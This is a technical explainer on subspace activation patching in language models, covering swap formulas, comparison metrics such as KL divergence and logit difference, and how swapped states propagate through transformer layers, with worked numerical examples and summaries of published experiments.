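# Swapping Subspaces of Language Model Representations and Measuring the Downstream Effect

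## Hidden states, subspaces and the replacement of one component

Subspace swapping, also known as subspace activation patching, is a method for studying how a language model produces its output. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one component of the model's internal state from the second run into the first, and continues the computation from the altered state. If the output shifts towards what the second input would have produced, the researcher takes this as evidence that the component carries the information that differs between the two inputs. The first input is called the base input, and the second is called the donor input, or the source in many papers. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside neural networks produce their behaviour.

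### What there is to replace

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all current models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the architecture as a series of additions. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention block gathers information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the current vector. A feed-forward block then computes something from that vector alone and adds its result as well:

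x_mid = x + attention(x and the vectors before it)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Each layer adds to the vector at a token position rather than overwriting it. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state, h. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state at the last position (the readout) and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

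The site is the layer and token position or positions where a researcher alters a state. The change can affect only later layers, at the same positions and those after them. In a recent experiment on multiple-choice questions, *StateSwap* (2026) overwrites entire hidden states at a chosen run of layers, leaves the other vectors at the point of intervention unchanged, and lets the model compute the rest normally.

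### The swap formula

The part of a hidden state h to be replaced is its component in a chosen subspace. In the simplest case, the subspace is spanned by one direction u, a vector of length one. The dot product u·h measures how far h extends along u, and the vector (u·h)u is the orthogonal projection of h onto that direction. Several directions at right angles to one another span a larger subspace, which consists of all their linear combinations. The projection of h onto this subspace is the sum of its projections onto the individual directions, and a single matrix P computes it as Ph. The remainder, h − Ph, lies in the orthogonal complement, the set of vectors at right angles to every direction in the subspace. Every hidden state splits into these two components in exactly one way, so changing one leaves the other unchanged.

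A subspace swap gives the base state the donor's component in the subspace and keeps the base's own complement:

h_new = h_base + P(h_donor − h_base)

Multiplied out, this is P h_donor + (I − P) h_base, where I is the identity matrix. The result is a hybrid state, part donor and part base. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) uses this expanded form. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the original form, but writes P for the list of directions and PPᵀ for the projection.

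To illustrate the formula with three-dimensional vectors, suppose the hidden state is (2, 0, 1) on the base input and (0, 4, 5) on the donor input. The donor state minus the base state is then (−2, 4, 4).

If the subspace lies along the first axis, u = (1, 0, 0), the projection keeps only the first number of the difference, −2. The hybrid state is then (0, 0, 1), which has the donor's first number and the base's other two. Swaps like this are simple to program. An example in the documentation of *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions, runs GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model) on "The capital of Spain is" and replaces three coordinates of one feed-forward output with their values from "The capital of Italy is".

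For the diagonal direction u = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the difference has a component of (−2 + 4)/√2 = √2. Adding √2 u = (1, 1, 0) to the base gives the hybrid state (3, 1, 1). None of its three numbers matches the donor's, but the sum of the first two does, at 4. The gap between those two numbers is still 2 and the third number is still 1, as in the base. The first number has moved away from the donor's 0, to a value that neither run produced.

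Which of the two swaps is the better experiment depends on how the rest of the network uses the state. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of the first two numbers, which is 2 for the base and 4 for the donor. The diagonal swap gives exactly 4. Swapping along the first axis gives 0, a change in the wrong direction, and swapping along the second gives 6. A researcher who tried only single coordinates would conclude that neither behaves as hypothesized, even though the state contains the variable as a simple sum.

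### Neighbouring operations

Three other interventions look similar but are used to answer different questions. The table shows each one applied to the same base and donor, where P is again the projection onto the diagonal direction.

| Operation | New state | In the example | Sum of first two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | h_base | (2, 0, 1) | 2 |
| Subspace swap | h_base + P(h_donor − h_base) | (3, 1, 1) | 4 |
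| Whole-state swap | h_donor | (0, 4, 5) | 4 |
| Deletion of the component | h_base − P h_base | (1, −1, 1) | 0 |
| Addition of a vector v = (2, 2, 0) | h_base + v | (4, 2, 1) | 6 |

Swapping the whole state, usually called activation patching, is the special case in which the subspace is the entire space. It requires no choice of direction, so it can show that a site matters but not which component of the state does. It also copies every other difference in the donor's state, such as the 5 in the third place.

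Deletion sets the component to zero, so it needs no donor, but the model may never produce that value on real text. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing a state or adding noise to it can push a model away from its natural activations and so undermine the conclusion. Some researchers instead replace the component with its average over many inputs.

Adding a vector moves every state by the same amount, whereas a swap sets the component to the donor's value. If the base already has that value, the swap does nothing, while an added vector pushes the state further. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that process images together with text, uses versions of both. One replaces a state's component along a set of concept directions with the component from another input. The other removes the original concept's component and adds an average direction for the new concept, at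 a strength that the experimenter has to choose. The swap has the advantage of needing no such choice, but it can still produce an unnatural state, because components from two real runs may form a combination that no input would produce.

### What a probe cannot show

An older way to study hidden states, which takes less compute, is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts some property of the input from the state. If a probe can distinguish singular from plural subjects, for example, the state must contain something that correlates with grammatical number, but the model may not use it. In the three-number example, the third number is 1 for the base and 5 for the donor, so a probe could separate the two inputs perfectly from that number alone. Yet the next layer doesn't use that number, so swapping it would change nothing. It is also hard to distinguish what the model has learned from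 what the probe has learned in training.

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used both methods on a version of BERT, an early transformer, that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed by a single word. For example, "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers", but without the "not", the sentence about flowers implies the one about plants. A simple algorithm can solve this task by finding the relation between the two words and reversing it if there is a negation. The paper tested whether the model stored that relation and used it. Probes found the relation with high accuracy at 34 of the 36 locations examined, so they did little to narrow down where the model stored and used it.

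The researchers then picked the most promising location and swapped whole vectors there between every pair of their 2,678 examples, about seven million swaps. If the vector held the word relation, the answer should change exactly when the two examples differed in that relation. This held without exception within four subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples would have been less than one hundred-millionth. The swaps therefore supported a narrower claim than the probes had suggested, but one about what information the model uses. They do not rule out a role for the other locations, because the researchers ran the full experiment at only one. The researchers also noted that whole vectors might be too coarse a unit.

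Newer models can still fail to use information that is present in their hidden states. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe recovered the direction of cause and effect from the hidden states with at least 0.94 accuracy on questions whose correct answer went against common sense. The models still gave confident wrong answers when asked to reply yes or no, but answered almost perfectly when the same choice was between A and B.

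Interventions also have a weakness, because a null result can have several explanations. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, gives only one, that the relevant information was somewhere else. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that the model may hold a second copy of the feature, or that normally inactive components may take over once the swap has altered the first copy.

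### From drug trials to subspaces

The reasoning behind these experiments comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces an effect. In an example from Judea Pearl, a drug acts on a disease directly but also gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The aspirin is a mediator, and the part of the drug's effect that passes through it is called the indirect effect.

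*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) dates the first hints of the current causal work on neural networks to 2017 and 2018. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to read grammatical number from the states of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that predates transformers. They then used the probes to adjust those states partway through difficult sentences, which markedly improved the network's choice of verb forms.

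*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced full mediation analysis to language models. It treated neurons and attention heads (the separate units of an attention block) as mediators, the components through which a change in the input affects the output. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, the researchers left "nurse" in the text and set that neuron to the value it takes when the text has "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word and held the neuron at its original value. In related tests on pronouns, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as intervening on all of them. Experimenters can observe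 a model on the same case with and without the treatment, which they cannot do with a patient.

The procedure soon came to consist of three runs. In Makelov and colleagues' version, the researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of a component. The second run, on "The Colosseum is in", produces "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum sentence but replaces the component's activation with the stored one. If the model now produces "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

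### Why directions and not neurons

A neuron, in the loose sense common in this literature, is a single coordinate of a vector. Neurons are the most convenient units to swap because there are finitely many and one can try them all, but most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so swapping one disturbs all of them. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so it has to place them along overlapping directions. Another reason is architectural. A feed-forward block gives the coordinates of its inner neurons some special status by applying a non-linear function to each one separately. Nothing comparable favours the residual stream's coordinates over any other set of axes, because the stream is a sum of vectors that later blocks mostly read through matrices.

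There is also direct evidence for directions, some of it from before transformers. In early word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "Spain" from that for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a vector close to "Paris", suggesting that one direction represents being a capital. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that models encode features as linear subspaces. It remains a hypothesis, and Mueller and colleagues list exceptions, including features for the days of the week that lie on a circle. A single direction cannot capture a position on a circle, though a two-dimensional subspace might.

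*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of the wrong choice in a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should return "true" only if both are 1. Its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to produce the values of two neurons. The output is the sum of these values minus 1.8, and a positive output means "true".

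Let the base input be (0, 1) and the donor input be (1, 1). If the first neuron represented the first input, swapping it should change the output from "false" to "true". The base's neuron values are −0.34 and 0.94, and the donor's first neuron value is 0.60, so the swap gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false". If we instead undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate, and rotate back, the output is 0.08, which is "true". The network therefore uses the first input, but represents it along a direction that doesn't match any single neuron.

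There are infinitely many directions to choose from when selecting a subspace to swap. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) looks for directions that stay stable under paraphrase and change with meaning. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains the subspace itself until swapping it yields a desired output. The method of selection matters because a search that rewards changes in the output will find directions that change the output, whatever role they normally have.

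### The inference at stake

In these experiments, the researcher hypothesizes that a certain component carries a certain variable and predicts how the output should change if that component took the donor's value. The researcher then makes the swap and compares the outputs, for example by the difference between two logits or the distance between probability distributions. If the predicted change appears, the researcher concludes that the component carries the variable.

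*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that patching allows researchers to make "definitive causal claims". This seems right for the narrow claim that altering the component changed the output, since the researcher altered one component at one site and nothing else. But the conclusion above is broader. It concerns what the component does when nobody intervenes, and the hybrid state may set off computations that ordinary inputs do not. Makelov and colleagues say that a swap should work if, and only if, the component faithfully represents the concept in the model's own computation, and the "only if" is the difficult half of this requirement. Tanyel and Ayvaz dispute the common habit of treating a larger change in the output as stronger evidence, arguing that swapping a trained component often changes the output more than swapping the whole state does. The experiments in the following sections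 test, on particular models, the inference from a swap's effect to the component's ordinary role. In several of them, the output changes as predicted but the conclusion remains in dispute.

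## Measuring how far the output moves

After a swap, a researcher can compare the next-token probability distribution from the altered run with the one from the ordinary run on the base input. The donor's distribution is often available too. Many metrics reduce this comparison to a single number, and a swap can succeed by one metric and fail by another.

One small example can illustrate most of these measures. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C. On the base input, the model gives them probabilities of (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). After the swap, it gives them (0.50, 0.35, 0.15), so 0.20 of the probability has moved from A to B.

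### Distances between whole distributions

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t) / Q(t))

where the sum runs over every token t. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. In the example,

KL(base ‖ after) = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.35) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.15) ≈ 0.108

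Exchanging the two distributions gives KL(after ‖ base) ≈ 0.128. The order matters because KL averages the log ratio using the first distribution's probabilities. For very small changes, the two orders give nearly the same value because both approach the same quadratic form. Its coefficients are the Fisher information, a matrix of the output's sensitivity to each direction of change.

For larger changes, the two directions of KL can differ widely. Suppose a swap raises one token from 0.1% to 20% and scales down all the others in proportion. KL(base ‖ after) is then only 0.22, because the base gives that token almost no weight, while KL(after ‖ base) is 0.88. Many swaps aim to make an unlikely answer likely. *Invariant Features in Language Models* reports KL(base ‖ after), which responds less to this kind of change.

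The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry. It compares each distribution with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2, and averages the results:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

In the example, M is (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) and the divergence is about 0.029. The divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.693, so one extreme case cannot dominate an average. It can also serve as a training objective. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses it to compare a patched run with an ordinary run in which the model reasons step by step. A low value there indicates success, because the patch is meant to restore the ordinary run's output.

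Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, here ½(0.20 + 0.20 + 0) = 0.20. It is easy to interpret as the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others, but it barely reflects changes in rare tokens. If a token's probability rises a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, this adds only about 0.001 to the distance.

Some researchers compare logits instead of probabilities, using the mean squared error, which averages (logit after − logit before)² over the vocabulary. But logits have no fixed zero point. If the logits in the example equal the log probabilities, the error is 0.28. Adding 1 to every post-swap logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but raises the error to 1.62. The average also gives each token equal weight, so in a real vocabulary it mostly reflects tokens that the model would almost never choose.

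*Invariant Features* reports both KL and squared error for the same swaps, and one sometimes rises while the other falls. One experiment swapped the nuisance component, which should hold wording and style. On Mistral-7B, KL fell from 0.124 with a donor that had the same meaning as the base to 0.109 with a donor that had a different meaning, while squared error rose from 0.581 to 0.612. The two measures moved in opposite directions in all nine models. When the researchers swapped the invariant component instead, both measures rose with the change of meaning, but on Mistral-7B KL rose more than ninefold while squared error little more than doubled.

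### Scores of particular answers

If the hypothesis concerns two specific answers, a researcher can ignore the rest of the vocabulary. The logit difference between A and B equals their log odds, because the softmax divides both by the same total:

logit(A) − logit(B) = ln(P(A) / P(B))

The swap in the example reduces the logit difference from 1.54 to 0.36. Makelov and colleagues use the same measure for indirect object identification, a task with sentences that mention Mary and John and then end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 should complete these with "Mary". The logit difference between the correct and the repeated name averages about 3.5, or odds of roughly 33 to 1 in favor of the correct name.

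To compare swaps across sentences, they calculate the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after) / (logit difference before)

In the three-token example this is 77%. At 100% the model gives the two answers equal probability, and above 100% it gives the new answer the higher probability. Other researchers instead divide by the gap in logit difference between the base and donor runs, so that 1 means full agreement with the donor on this measure. If the donor input gives (0.15, 0.70, 0.15), its logit difference is −1.54 and the same swap scores only 0.38. Percentages from different papers are therefore comparable only if their denominators match.

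Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. The swap in the example counts as a failure because A is still the most likely token. Makelov and colleagues found a similar gap on real sentences, where swapping a single direction in one of GPT-2's feed-forward layers produced an average FLDD of 46.7% but an interchange accuracy of 4.2%. They prefer FLDD because several components often contribute to the same signal, and three components of this strength would together change the prediction. But an average FLDD can mislead. Swapping another direction made the model switch names in only 45.1% of cases, although the average FLDD was 111.5%, which would suggest that it usually switched.

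Choosing sensible tokens for the logit difference is harder when a task has more than two possible answers. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model describes its confidence in one of ten phrases, such as "Highly likely", and the measure is the logit of the original phrase minus the average logit of the other nine. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses questions with four options and compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the average across all four. The reason given is that some components help the correct option by lowering the logits of the other options, which the correct option's logit alone would not show.

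Answers of several tokens need another adjustment. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) studies models that read numbers from bar charts, where two numbers may begin with the same token. It scores each answer by adding the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the answer's earlier tokens, and then takes the difference between the two totals.

None of these scores measures changes outside the chosen answers. If the swap had produced (0.050, 0.035, 0.915), the log odds between A and B would still be 0.36, although the model would now almost always choose C.

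### Movement towards a target

Distances from the base have the opposite weakness, because they measure the size of the movement but not its direction. If the swap had produced (0.50, 0.15, 0.35), so that C gained instead of B, KL(base ‖ after) would still be 0.108. The base gave B and C the same probability, and the formula doesn't include which one the researcher expected to gain. The other whole-distribution distances would not change either.

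One remedy is to measure the distance to a target, usually the donor's distribution, before and after the intervention:

R = 1 − D(target ‖ after) / D(target ‖ before)

Here D is a divergence such as KL. R is 1 if the output matches the target exactly, 0 if it is as far from the target as before, and negative if it has moved further away. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, use this measure with KL. Their intervention, which is related to the subspace swap, adds or subtracts selected parts of the difference between two hidden states.

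The table compares three possible outputs in the example, taking (0.15, 0.70, 0.15) as the target. The last column shows the output of a model that now gives every token the same probability.

| Measure | (0.50, 0.35, 0.15) | (0.50, 0.15, 0.35) | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ after) | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.280 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.069 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
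| Log odds of A against B | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0 |
| FLDD | 77% | 22% | 100% |
| R | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Most likely token | A | A | three-way tie |

R is clearly higher for the swap that favoured B than for the one that favoured C. The second swap still scores slightly above zero because the base gave A far more probability than the target did, so reducing it raises R regardless of where that probability goes.

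The last column shows a more serious problem, because an intervention that only destroyed the prediction would score better on both FLDD and R than one that moved probability to the right token. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the logit difference has this problem. When a model starts out confident in one answer, any general damage reduces that confidence and looks like progress towards the other. They advise checking each answer's score as well. The arithmetic above shows that measuring the distance to a target does not solve the problem.

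As a control, Ahtesham and Zhong repeated their experiment with changes of the same length along other learned directions. When they moved states towards the original input in this way, the median R was within 0.01 of zero in all seven models, so a change of that size was not enough to produce the effect by itself.

### Small denominators, trimming and truncation

Any measure that divides by a starting distance becomes unstable when that distance is small. If the divergence from the target is 0.8 before a swap and 0.809 after, R is about −0.01. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.010, the absolute change is the same but R is −9. Because R cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit, such cases pull the average down. If 49 pairs have R = 0.17 and one has R = −9, the mean is slightly negative.

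For the model Falcon3, Ahtesham and Zhong found a median R of 0.169 but a negative mean, so they chose medians as their main statistic. Extreme values have little effect on the median, but this also means that it can fail to reflect a real minority of pairs. The median could be positive even if an intervention moved 40% of pairs strongly in the wrong direction.

Another option is to drop the problematic pairs. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) removes pairs whose two runs have nearly the same logit difference, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* confirms that no denominator is below one millionth, which rules out division by almost zero but would still allow a denominator of 0.001.

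Ahtesham and Zhong exclude pairs whose starting KL lies outside the 5th to 95th percentile, which leaves about 450 of 500. Only the lower cut removes small denominators. The upper cut removes the pairs whose outputs differed most to begin with, so the result applies to moderately different inputs.

Plain KL has no denominator, so averaging it is less risky. *Invariant Features* reports mean KL with 95% bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling its 1,400 groups of sentences 1,000 times. The intervals are very narrow, such as 0.1152 ± 0.0006 for invariant-component swaps at layer 8 of Mistral-7B. This indicates that another sample of similar groups would give nearly the same mean, but not that most groups have a KL close to it.

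KL can be calculated over all or part of the vocabulary. Ahtesham and Zhong use only the 100 tokens that are most likely under the target, and rescale both distributions to sum to 1 over those tokens. This keeps thousands of very unlikely tokens out of the sum, but the result doesn't show how much probability has moved from the 100 tokens to others. Suppose the cut-off is two tokens, which have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 under the target and 0.06 and 0.03 after the swap. Both pairs become (⅔, ⅓) after rescaling, so the truncated KL is zero. The full KL is at least 1.85 nats, since 81% of the probability has moved to other tokens. Reporting the total probability of the retained tokens would reveal this shift.

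### Studies that compared the measures

By 2023, many researchers were using activation patching, but they had little agreement on how to score it. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) published what they believed was the first systematic study of such choices. They patched whole components rather than subspaces, copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run on an altered prompt. They then compared two ways to score the effect, the probability of the right answer and the logit difference.

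One experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Earlier work had suggested that the model retrieves such facts at the last token of the subject. The researchers replaced the subject, then restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and added up the effects at each position. The last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they added random noise to the subject instead of replacing it, the ratios were 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by the second measure. The evidence for the earlier claim therefore depended partly on the choice of measure.

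Their other main finding was that measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that noticeably hurt its performance on the task with Mary and John. The researchers counted a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the average, which for a harmful head meant lowering the probability by at least 0.027. But the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the altered run, so it could barely fall that far. One of the heads scored −0.022 and was missed. With a stronger alteration, which replaced every name, the probability started at 0.0005 and the measure missed both heads. The logit difference has no lower limit and could still detect them.

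Zhang and Nanda recommended the logit difference over probability and called KL divergence a reasonable choice for tracking the whole output. Heimersheim and Nanda reached a similar view from their own experience. They argue that each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream. A component that adds 2 to a logit always contributes the same amount to the logit difference, but it may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Accuracy is worse for exploration, because it registers an effect only for the component that pushes the answer over the threshold. They consider it more suitable for confirming a finished hypothesis, where the question is whether the model gets the answer right.

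They advised computing several measures, since each takes little extra work once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the measures disagree. This is good advice for tasks with two clear answers, but it is harder to apply to a swap meant to change the meaning of an open-ended sentence, where there may be no obvious pair of tokens to compare. The advice also comes from a small group of researchers, as Neel Nanda is an author of both studies and of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

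Later work has often followed the first half of the advice. *Verbal Confidence* reports how often the first token changes alongside the logit difference, and the persona study also checks whether the correct option becomes the highest of the four. *Weight Patching* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions, mainly measures how similar an internal vector is to a reference vector. As a check, the researchers repeated the search with KL on the output and found nearly the same attention heads and neurons. This agreement is reassuring about which components matter in that task, but two measures can rank components similarly and still differ greatly on the size of the effects.

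Sometimes a measurement fails because of the question put to the model rather than the formula. In one test in *LLMs are Bayesian*, the prompt asks whether a value exceeds a threshold, and the score is computed from the logits of "Yes" and "No". Replacing the final hidden state reproduced the donor's output distribution, as expected, but the yes/no logits did not match the task's mathematically predicted probabilities, even in a control. The researchers concluded that the yes/no format was unsuitable for measuring that quantity, and in their main tests they used the model's probabilities for continuing the sequence instead.

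## How a replaced component travels through later layers

A subspace swap changes a single vector, and the rest of the network then computes the output from it. Let h be the base's hidden state at the site, and let δ = P(h_donor − h_base) be the change that the swap makes. In the ordinary run, the next layer adds some vector f(h) to the state. In the altered run it adds f(h + δ) instead. After that layer, the two runs therefore differ by

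δ_next = δ + f(h + δ) − f(h)

The first term is the original change, which the residual connection carries past the layer's blocks unaltered. The other two terms together give the layer's response, which is what it adds to the hybrid state minus what it would have added to the base state. The same formula applies at every later layer, starting each time from the new δ.

In the earlier three-number example, a swap along the diagonal added δ = (1, 1, 0) to the state (2, 0, 1). Suppose the next layer adds the sum of the first two numbers to the third. That sum is 2 in the ordinary run and 4 in the altered one, so δ_next = (1, 1, 2). The third number lies in the complement, which the swap did not change, but it now differs between the runs. A subspace swap holds the complement fixed only at the site of the swap. The complement changes from the next layer on, as it must for the component to influence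 anything outside its own subspace.

For small changes, the response is approximately Jδ, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of f's partial derivatives at h:

δ_next ≈ δ + Jδ = (I + J)δ

Over two layers with Jacobians J₁ and J₂, the change becomes

(I + J₂)(I + J₁)δ = δ + J₁δ + J₂δ + J₂J₁δ

Each term corresponds to one route: straight along the residual stream, through the first layer only, through the second only, or through both. The number of routes doubles with each added layer.

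The approximation can fail badly if the swap pushes the state past a threshold. Suppose the layer in the example added only the amount by which the sum exceeds 3. It would add 0 to the base state and 1 to the hybrid state. But its slope at the base state is zero, so the first-order formula predicts no response.

### Normalisation

In most current models, each block first divides its copy of the residual stream vector by the vector's root mean square (RMS), the square root of its average squared coordinate. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which the following example leaves out.

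Replacing the first coordinate of a two-coordinate state (1, 3) with 4 raises the state's RMS from √5 ≈ 2.24 to √12.5 ≈ 3.54. The second coordinate is still 3 in the residual stream, but after normalisation later layers now receive it as 0.85 instead of 1.34. The first coordinate is four times as large in the stream but only about two and a half times as large after normalisation.

Swapping the first coordinate will therefore change the output of a block that uses only the second. In a real model with thousands of coordinates, one direction usually contributes a small share of the vector's length, so swapping it has a weaker effect, though it still rescales the block's entire input.

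### Routes to the output

If the site is at the last position, the residual stream carries the change to the final hidden state, so it can reach the output even if no later block responds to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use "direct effect" for the change in the output when every other component keeps its ordinary value. Later blocks at the last position also respond to the change, so their attention may gather different information from earlier positions.

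A swap at an earlier position can affect the next token only if at least one attention head carries the change to the last position. A head at the last position computes a query from its own hidden state, and a key and a value from the hidden state at each position it can attend to. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, the softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. The swap can therefore change the key, which affects how much the head attends to that position, or the value, which affects what the head retrieves from it.

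The routes through the keys and the values can change a head's output in opposite directions. Suppose a head attends equally to two earlier positions with values of 2 and 6, so it outputs 4. If a swap at the first position raises that position's value from 2 to 4, the output rises to 5. If the swap instead raises the position's attention score by ln 3, the weights become 0.75 and 0.25, and the output falls to 3. Freezing the attention weights at their pre-swap levels blocks the route through the keys but not the one through the values.

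A swap at an earlier position can therefore come at too late a layer to affect the output. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small transformers to write a rationale followed by a claim that a program can check. Some versions had an extra training objective that made the correct claim predictable from the rationale's hidden states. In a synthetic task, replacing those states at layer 0 changed the claim in 73–89% of cases for these versions and in 31% for a version without the objective. Replacing them at layer 1, the final block, had no effect on the claim in any version. This result follows from the architecture alone, since no attention block remains to carry a change from the rationale to the claim. It confirms that the intervention works as intended but does not show what the late rationale states contain.

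A swap at the last position can have little effect if it is made in an early layer. The state there still mostly reflects its own token, and attention in later layers will gather the relevant information from the base input's other positions, which the swap did not change. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) reports this pattern in models that take speech as input and make little use of its intonation. Replacing the state at the answer position had almost no effect at layer 1 but shifted the answer at layer 26 of a Qwen model and layer 25 of Phi-4. Replacing the states at all positions in those later layers was less reliable and could move the answer in the opposite direction.

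*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) tracks the same movement of information between positions in models that recover from corrupted input. At the earliest layers of a small model, patching a single position had the most effect at the corrupted tokens. By layers 3 and 4, patching uncorrupted positions had more effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. In pretrained models, too, corrupted positions mattered most early on and uncorrupted ones mattered more later. If patching one position at one layer has no effect, the information may therefore have already moved elsewhere or not yet arrived.

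### Ambiguous words, swapped at every layer

The most detailed recent example of this dependence on depth is *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026), which studies words with two meanings. It uses pairs of sentences such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". At each layer in turn, the researchers replaced the whole hidden state at the ambiguous word with the one from the other sentence, in both directions, and let the model finish its computation. Because they replaced the whole state and not just a subspace, none of the original state remained at that word in that layer.

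The models were GPT-2 Small with 12 layers, Llama-3.2-3B with 28 and Qwen2.5-32B with 64. The sentence pairs included homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated, and words such as "mouse" that have acquired a newer, related meaning. The word had to be at the same position in both sentences, and the researchers kept only pairs for which the model's predictions differed clearly. This left 66 to 86 homonym pairs and 25 to 36 pairs with related meanings, depending on the model.

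The sentences also have to differ before the ambiguous word, because these models compute their state at each word only from that word and the ones before it. One example in the paper, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", would not work because the model's state at "bank" is identical in both, so swapping it changes nothing.

The first measure is the share of the ten most likely tokens that match the donor's. The second, called swap effectiveness, is a ratio of two KL divergences:

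swap effectiveness = KL(after ‖ base) / KL(after ‖ donor)

The table gives the results for homonyms. Ranges cover the two directions of the swap.

| Model | Overlap, early layers | Overlap, middle layers | Overlap, late layers | Swap effectiveness, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 | 820–1,033 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 | 621–677 |
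| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 | 965–1,298 |

The early overlaps probably don't reflect any effect of the swap. The selection rule allowed pairs that already shared up to 40% of their top predictions, so an overlap of 0.34 could have existed before the swap. The early ratios, 0.11–0.14 for GPT-2 and 0.05–0.11 for Llama, support this reading.

The near-perfect results of late swaps are close to automatic. "Bank" is the third word of six, and a change there in the final layer could not reach the end of the sentence, so these results are possible only if the predictions come from the ambiguous word's position. At that position, replacing the whole state after the last layer reproduces the donor's prediction exactly, whatever the state contains, because only the final normalisation and the output matrix remain. A swap that copies nearly the entire remaining computation would also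 give similar results in both directions whether or not the encoding is genuine, although Scott and colleagues cite that similarity as a sign that it is.

Swaps in the middle layers are more informative. Attention there can still gather the base's context, and many blocks have yet to process the swapped representation, but in the two smaller models the swap already makes roughly 70–80% of the top predictions match the donor's. By this depth, the model has evidently stored much of the word's meaning at the word's own position.

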